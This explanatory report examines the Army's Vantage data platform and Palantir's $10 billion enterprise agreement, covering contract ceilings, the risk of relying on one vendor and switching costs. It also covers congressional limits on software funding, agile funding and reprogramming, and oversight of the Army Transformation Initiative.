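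Vantage began as a prototype called the Army Leader Dashboard and got its own product office in 2020. Palantir received a $458 million production agreement for it in late 2019, and by November 2022 the platform had more than 43,000 active accounts, according to Inside Defense. When the Army renewed the work in December 2024, Palantir said Vantage had supported over 100,000 users and drew on more than 180 data sources. The two user figures aren't directly comparable because the later one seems to include people who had stopped using the platform.

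The Army has twice planned a successor to Vantage. It first asked companies for information about a replacement, which ExecutiveGov's *Army Requests Information on New Enterprise Data Analytics Platform Development* describes as Army Data Platform 2.0. Defense One (2024) reported that the December 2024 contract was meant to keep Vantage running while the Army planned a follow-on called Army Data Platform.

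But Vantage has since become more central. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, ordered all commands to move their business and readiness data onto it by March 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *Army Directs Full Data Migration to Vantage to Boost Readiness, AI Integration*). In April, 42 teams spent five days building AI workflows on Vantage with Palantir's tools (U.S. Army's *Soldiers don't wait for AI they build it*). Use is uneven, though, and the Army acknowledged after a February competition that many soldiers and leaders did not know what the platform offered (U.S. Army's *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'*).

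TITAN is easier for Congress to check because the Army buys it as vehicles, which can be counted. Vantage has no comparable unit, because an account may belong to a daily user or to someone who logged in once. TITAN also processes fresh sensor data about an enemy, while Vantage mostly holds the Army's own records.

Palantir supplies software for both, and its role is growing. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer for its next-generation command network, and that layer includes Palantir's Foundry software.

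### What the $10 billion ceiling means

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that merged 75 contracts. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 and a subcontractor on 60. The agreement lasts up to ten years, offers volume discounts and lets other Defense Department agencies place orders. Garciga said the Army would use it to buy software for Vantage, for the Army intelligence data platform and for smaller projects, according to Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

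The award notice, reproduced in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025), lists "the amount of this action" as $10 billion. That is easy to mistake for spending. The U.S. Army (2025) described the figure as the contract's maximum potential value, with no specific obligation or commitment behind it. Danielle Moyer of Army Contracting Command said the Army had to pay only a minimum guarantee, which she did not disclose (Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025)). Total spending can therefore fall anywhere in this range:

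$$\text{minimum guarantee} \le \text{total orders} \le \$10\text{ billion}$$

Congress did not appropriate the $10 billion, and the ceiling adds no money to any budget line. A program with $20 million available for software can order up to $20 million worth, however much room remains under the ceiling. The previous Vantage contract also had a ceiling, about $618.9 million, that was higher than the $400.7 million the Army awarded in December 2024, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025).

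The agreement has no budget line of its own because the Army funds each order separately. An office running an existing platform would normally use operation and maintenance money, while one building new software might use research and development money. To find out what the Army spends through the agreement each year, Congress would need a list of the orders and the budget line that funds each one.

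The House Appropriations Committee's FY2026 report has no item on Army data platforms, cloud computing or software purchasing. In the closest item, the committee urged the Navy to explore commercial software, bought at a firm fixed price, for managing supply chains and other acquisition problems. It also ordered a report within 90 days of the act, by 4 May 2026. The item suggests that the committee favors commercial software, but it does not require the Army to do anything.

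### Savings and dependence on one company

The Army justifies consolidation by saying that separate offices were buying the same software on different terms. Moyer told Nextgov that the Army needed to know whether it had bought something twice or paid two prices for it. The new agreement lists products and services separately, so an office can order just what it needs. Buying directly also avoids the fees that resellers and prime contractors add.

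The Army estimates that its first enterprise contracts, which include deals with other companies, could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetimes (U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition*). That estimate depends on what the Army would have bought otherwise. A 20 percent discount saves $2 million on $10 million of software that an office was going to buy anyway. But if the office buys software it did not need because of the discount, the Army loses money.

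One concern is that the Army received only one bid, so competition did not test the price. The single bid is unsurprising because the agreement replaced Palantir's existing contracts. The Army can compare the new prices with what it used to pay Palantir, but not with what a rival would charge. Four months earlier, the Army had canceled plans for a separate $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

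Moyer said the Army could leave "without any repercussions" if a competitor offered a better deal. That may be true of the contract, but staff would still have to move the data, reconnect the source databases, retrain users and rebuild applications that depend on Palantir's tools. Suppose Palantir charges $40 million a year, a rival would charge $30 million for the same work, and switching costs $50 million. The Army would need five years to break even. Switching becomes more expensive as the Army moves data onto Vantage, as Garciga ordered, and as soldiers build AI workflows there.

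The Army still holds some competitions. After a three-phase selection, it awarded Palantir $48.1 million in September 2026 to replace nine older ammunition management systems (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Palantir also supplies part of the command network's data layer, but another company, Raft, provides the layer's data registries and the tools that convert data between formats.

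The most useful protection would be a contractual right to export the data in a common format, with a record of how the software linked the data. When the Army announced the Palantir agreement, it promised discounts and flexibility but did not mention such terms.

### Why software fits the accounts badly

The ammunition contract gives Palantir 12 months to develop the software and then five years to support it. This schedule appears to fit the budget, with development money first and operation and maintenance money afterwards. But users will probably want new features once they start using the software. In a single week, the same engineer might repair a broken database connection, which is maintenance, and build a new forecasting tool, which may count as development.

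The Army has to estimate how much it will spend on software repairs and how much on new features long before it knows what users will ask for. If it sets aside too much for repairs and too little for new features, it cannot simply spend the surplus on development. Subscriptions make these categories even harder to separate, because one fee may cover hosting, repairs and improvements.

At the Army's request, Congress moved $32.370 million and $126.994 million in FY2026 software money from two procurement lines to operation and maintenance for "software enabled automation". That label does not name Vantage or any other data platform, so the combined $159.364 million should not be counted as data-platform spending.

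The move let the Army use the money for running costs but gave it two years less to commit it.

A broader solution would be to fund software with a single kind of money that covers development, purchase and upkeep. The FY2026 negotiators found "no new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for such a change, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's copy of the joint statement. They wanted the Pentagon to make full use of its existing flexibility first, and strongly discouraged it from changing the funding structure in its FY2027 request.

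The software transfers partly support the negotiators' position, since they show that Congress can move money between categories when the Army asks during the budget process. But they would not have helped a manager who discovered the problem midyear.

### The dispute over agile funding

The Army also wanted to move money more easily between programs in the same account. Its "agile funding" proposal covered drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare, all of which change quickly. If an enemy learned to jam a drone's radio link in March, the Army might want to stop work on that drone and spend the money on a jam-resistant model or a better jammer. It could do so at once under one broad budget line, but under separate lines it may have to ask Congress and wait.

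The FY2026 request included five agile development lines for these technologies, totaling $690.272 million. Appropriators provided the full amount but moved it into conventional lines, so the Army did not get the freedom to shift it across each portfolio.

Appropriators accepted all 13 line consolidations that the Army requested. Consolidation can make it easier to move money between activities. For example, three separate $20 million lines each have a reprogramming threshold of $4 million. If Congress merges them into one $60 million line, the Army can move money among the three activities without crossing a budget line.

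The Army also asked Congress to raise the $15 million reprogramming limit to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research and development. If the separate 20 percent limit had stayed in place, the limit for TITAN's FY2026 procurement line would have risen from $15 million to about $47.3 million. The limit for TITAN's main development line would not have changed, because the 20 percent rule already determines it.

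The negotiators refused the higher limits and discouraged the Pentagon from making similar requests. Defense Daily's *Appropriators Don’t Grant Army’s Full Agile Funding Push, ‘Discourage’ Future Requests* reported that the Army got less than the full flexibility it had sought.

The negotiators argued that higher limits alone were unlikely to improve how programs spend their money, and that the Pentagon could fix many of its delays itself. They also worried about companies and program offices. A manufacturer may hesitate to hire workers for a drone if the Army can move the drone's funding elsewhere midyear without Congress's approval.

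They also blamed the Pentagon for part of the wait. They wrote that their subcommittees spend much of the time on each large request waiting for details that should have come with it. They gave no figures, but the claim would be easy to check by comparing the dates when each request arrived, when its details were complete and when Congress decided.

Both sides want the Army to adapt faster. The same negotiators described the pace of innovation in Russia's war against Ukraine as an urgent warning. Faster paperwork would help more when the Army knows early what it needs than when a technology changes late in the year. For FY2026, requests that combined several reprogrammings were due by 30 June.

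### The Army Transformation Initiative

The Army Transformation Initiative was another reason for the House committee to be wary of giving the Army more freedom. On 30 April 2025, the defense secretary ordered the Army to speed up some programs, drop others and reorganize its forces. The resulting plan reached Congress while the House subcommittee was preparing its FY2026 bill.

The committee supported the aim of a leaner Army but was "disconcerted" by how the service had presented the plan. It said it could not fully consider the plan in its bill because the Army had not provided complete budget details or explained the tradeoffs and risks of its proposed cuts. The committee funded several programs that the Army wanted to cancel but agreed to end the M10 Booker combat vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Back Army’s M-10 Booker Cancellation, Rebuke Other Proposed Cuts*.

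The committee directed the Army secretary and chief of staff to brief the House and Senate defense subcommittees by 31 July 2025. The briefing had to cover the plan's effect on the FY2026 budget and later years, the gaps that canceled programs would leave, and how the Army would carry out the changes. The committee also asked for 30 days' notice before any further changes. The briefing deadline came six months before the FY2026 act became law, so the committee was relying on the Army's cooperation.

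Senate appropriators were still dissatisfied when that deadline arrived. Schere and Minadeo (2025) reported on 31 July, in *Senate appropriators reprimand Army for being hush-hush on transformation initiative details*, that the appropriators had demanded more detail in their own FY2026 bill and required quarterly briefings from the same two leaders. By then, all four congressional defense committees had pressed the Army to explain its decisions.

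In its FY2027 draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee noted a "modest improvement" in how promptly the executive branch sent budget details, but added several new reporting requirements. The assessment covered the whole Pentagon, so it may not reflect the Army's own record. The committee also complained that requests for multiyear contract authority arrived months after the main budget.

In the Senate draft, the committee also advises the services to avoid dramatic changes to their requirements and purchases from year to year, so that manufacturers have steadier demand. That advice is somewhat at odds with agile funding. The FY2026 limits on moving money are still the latest that Congress has enacted.
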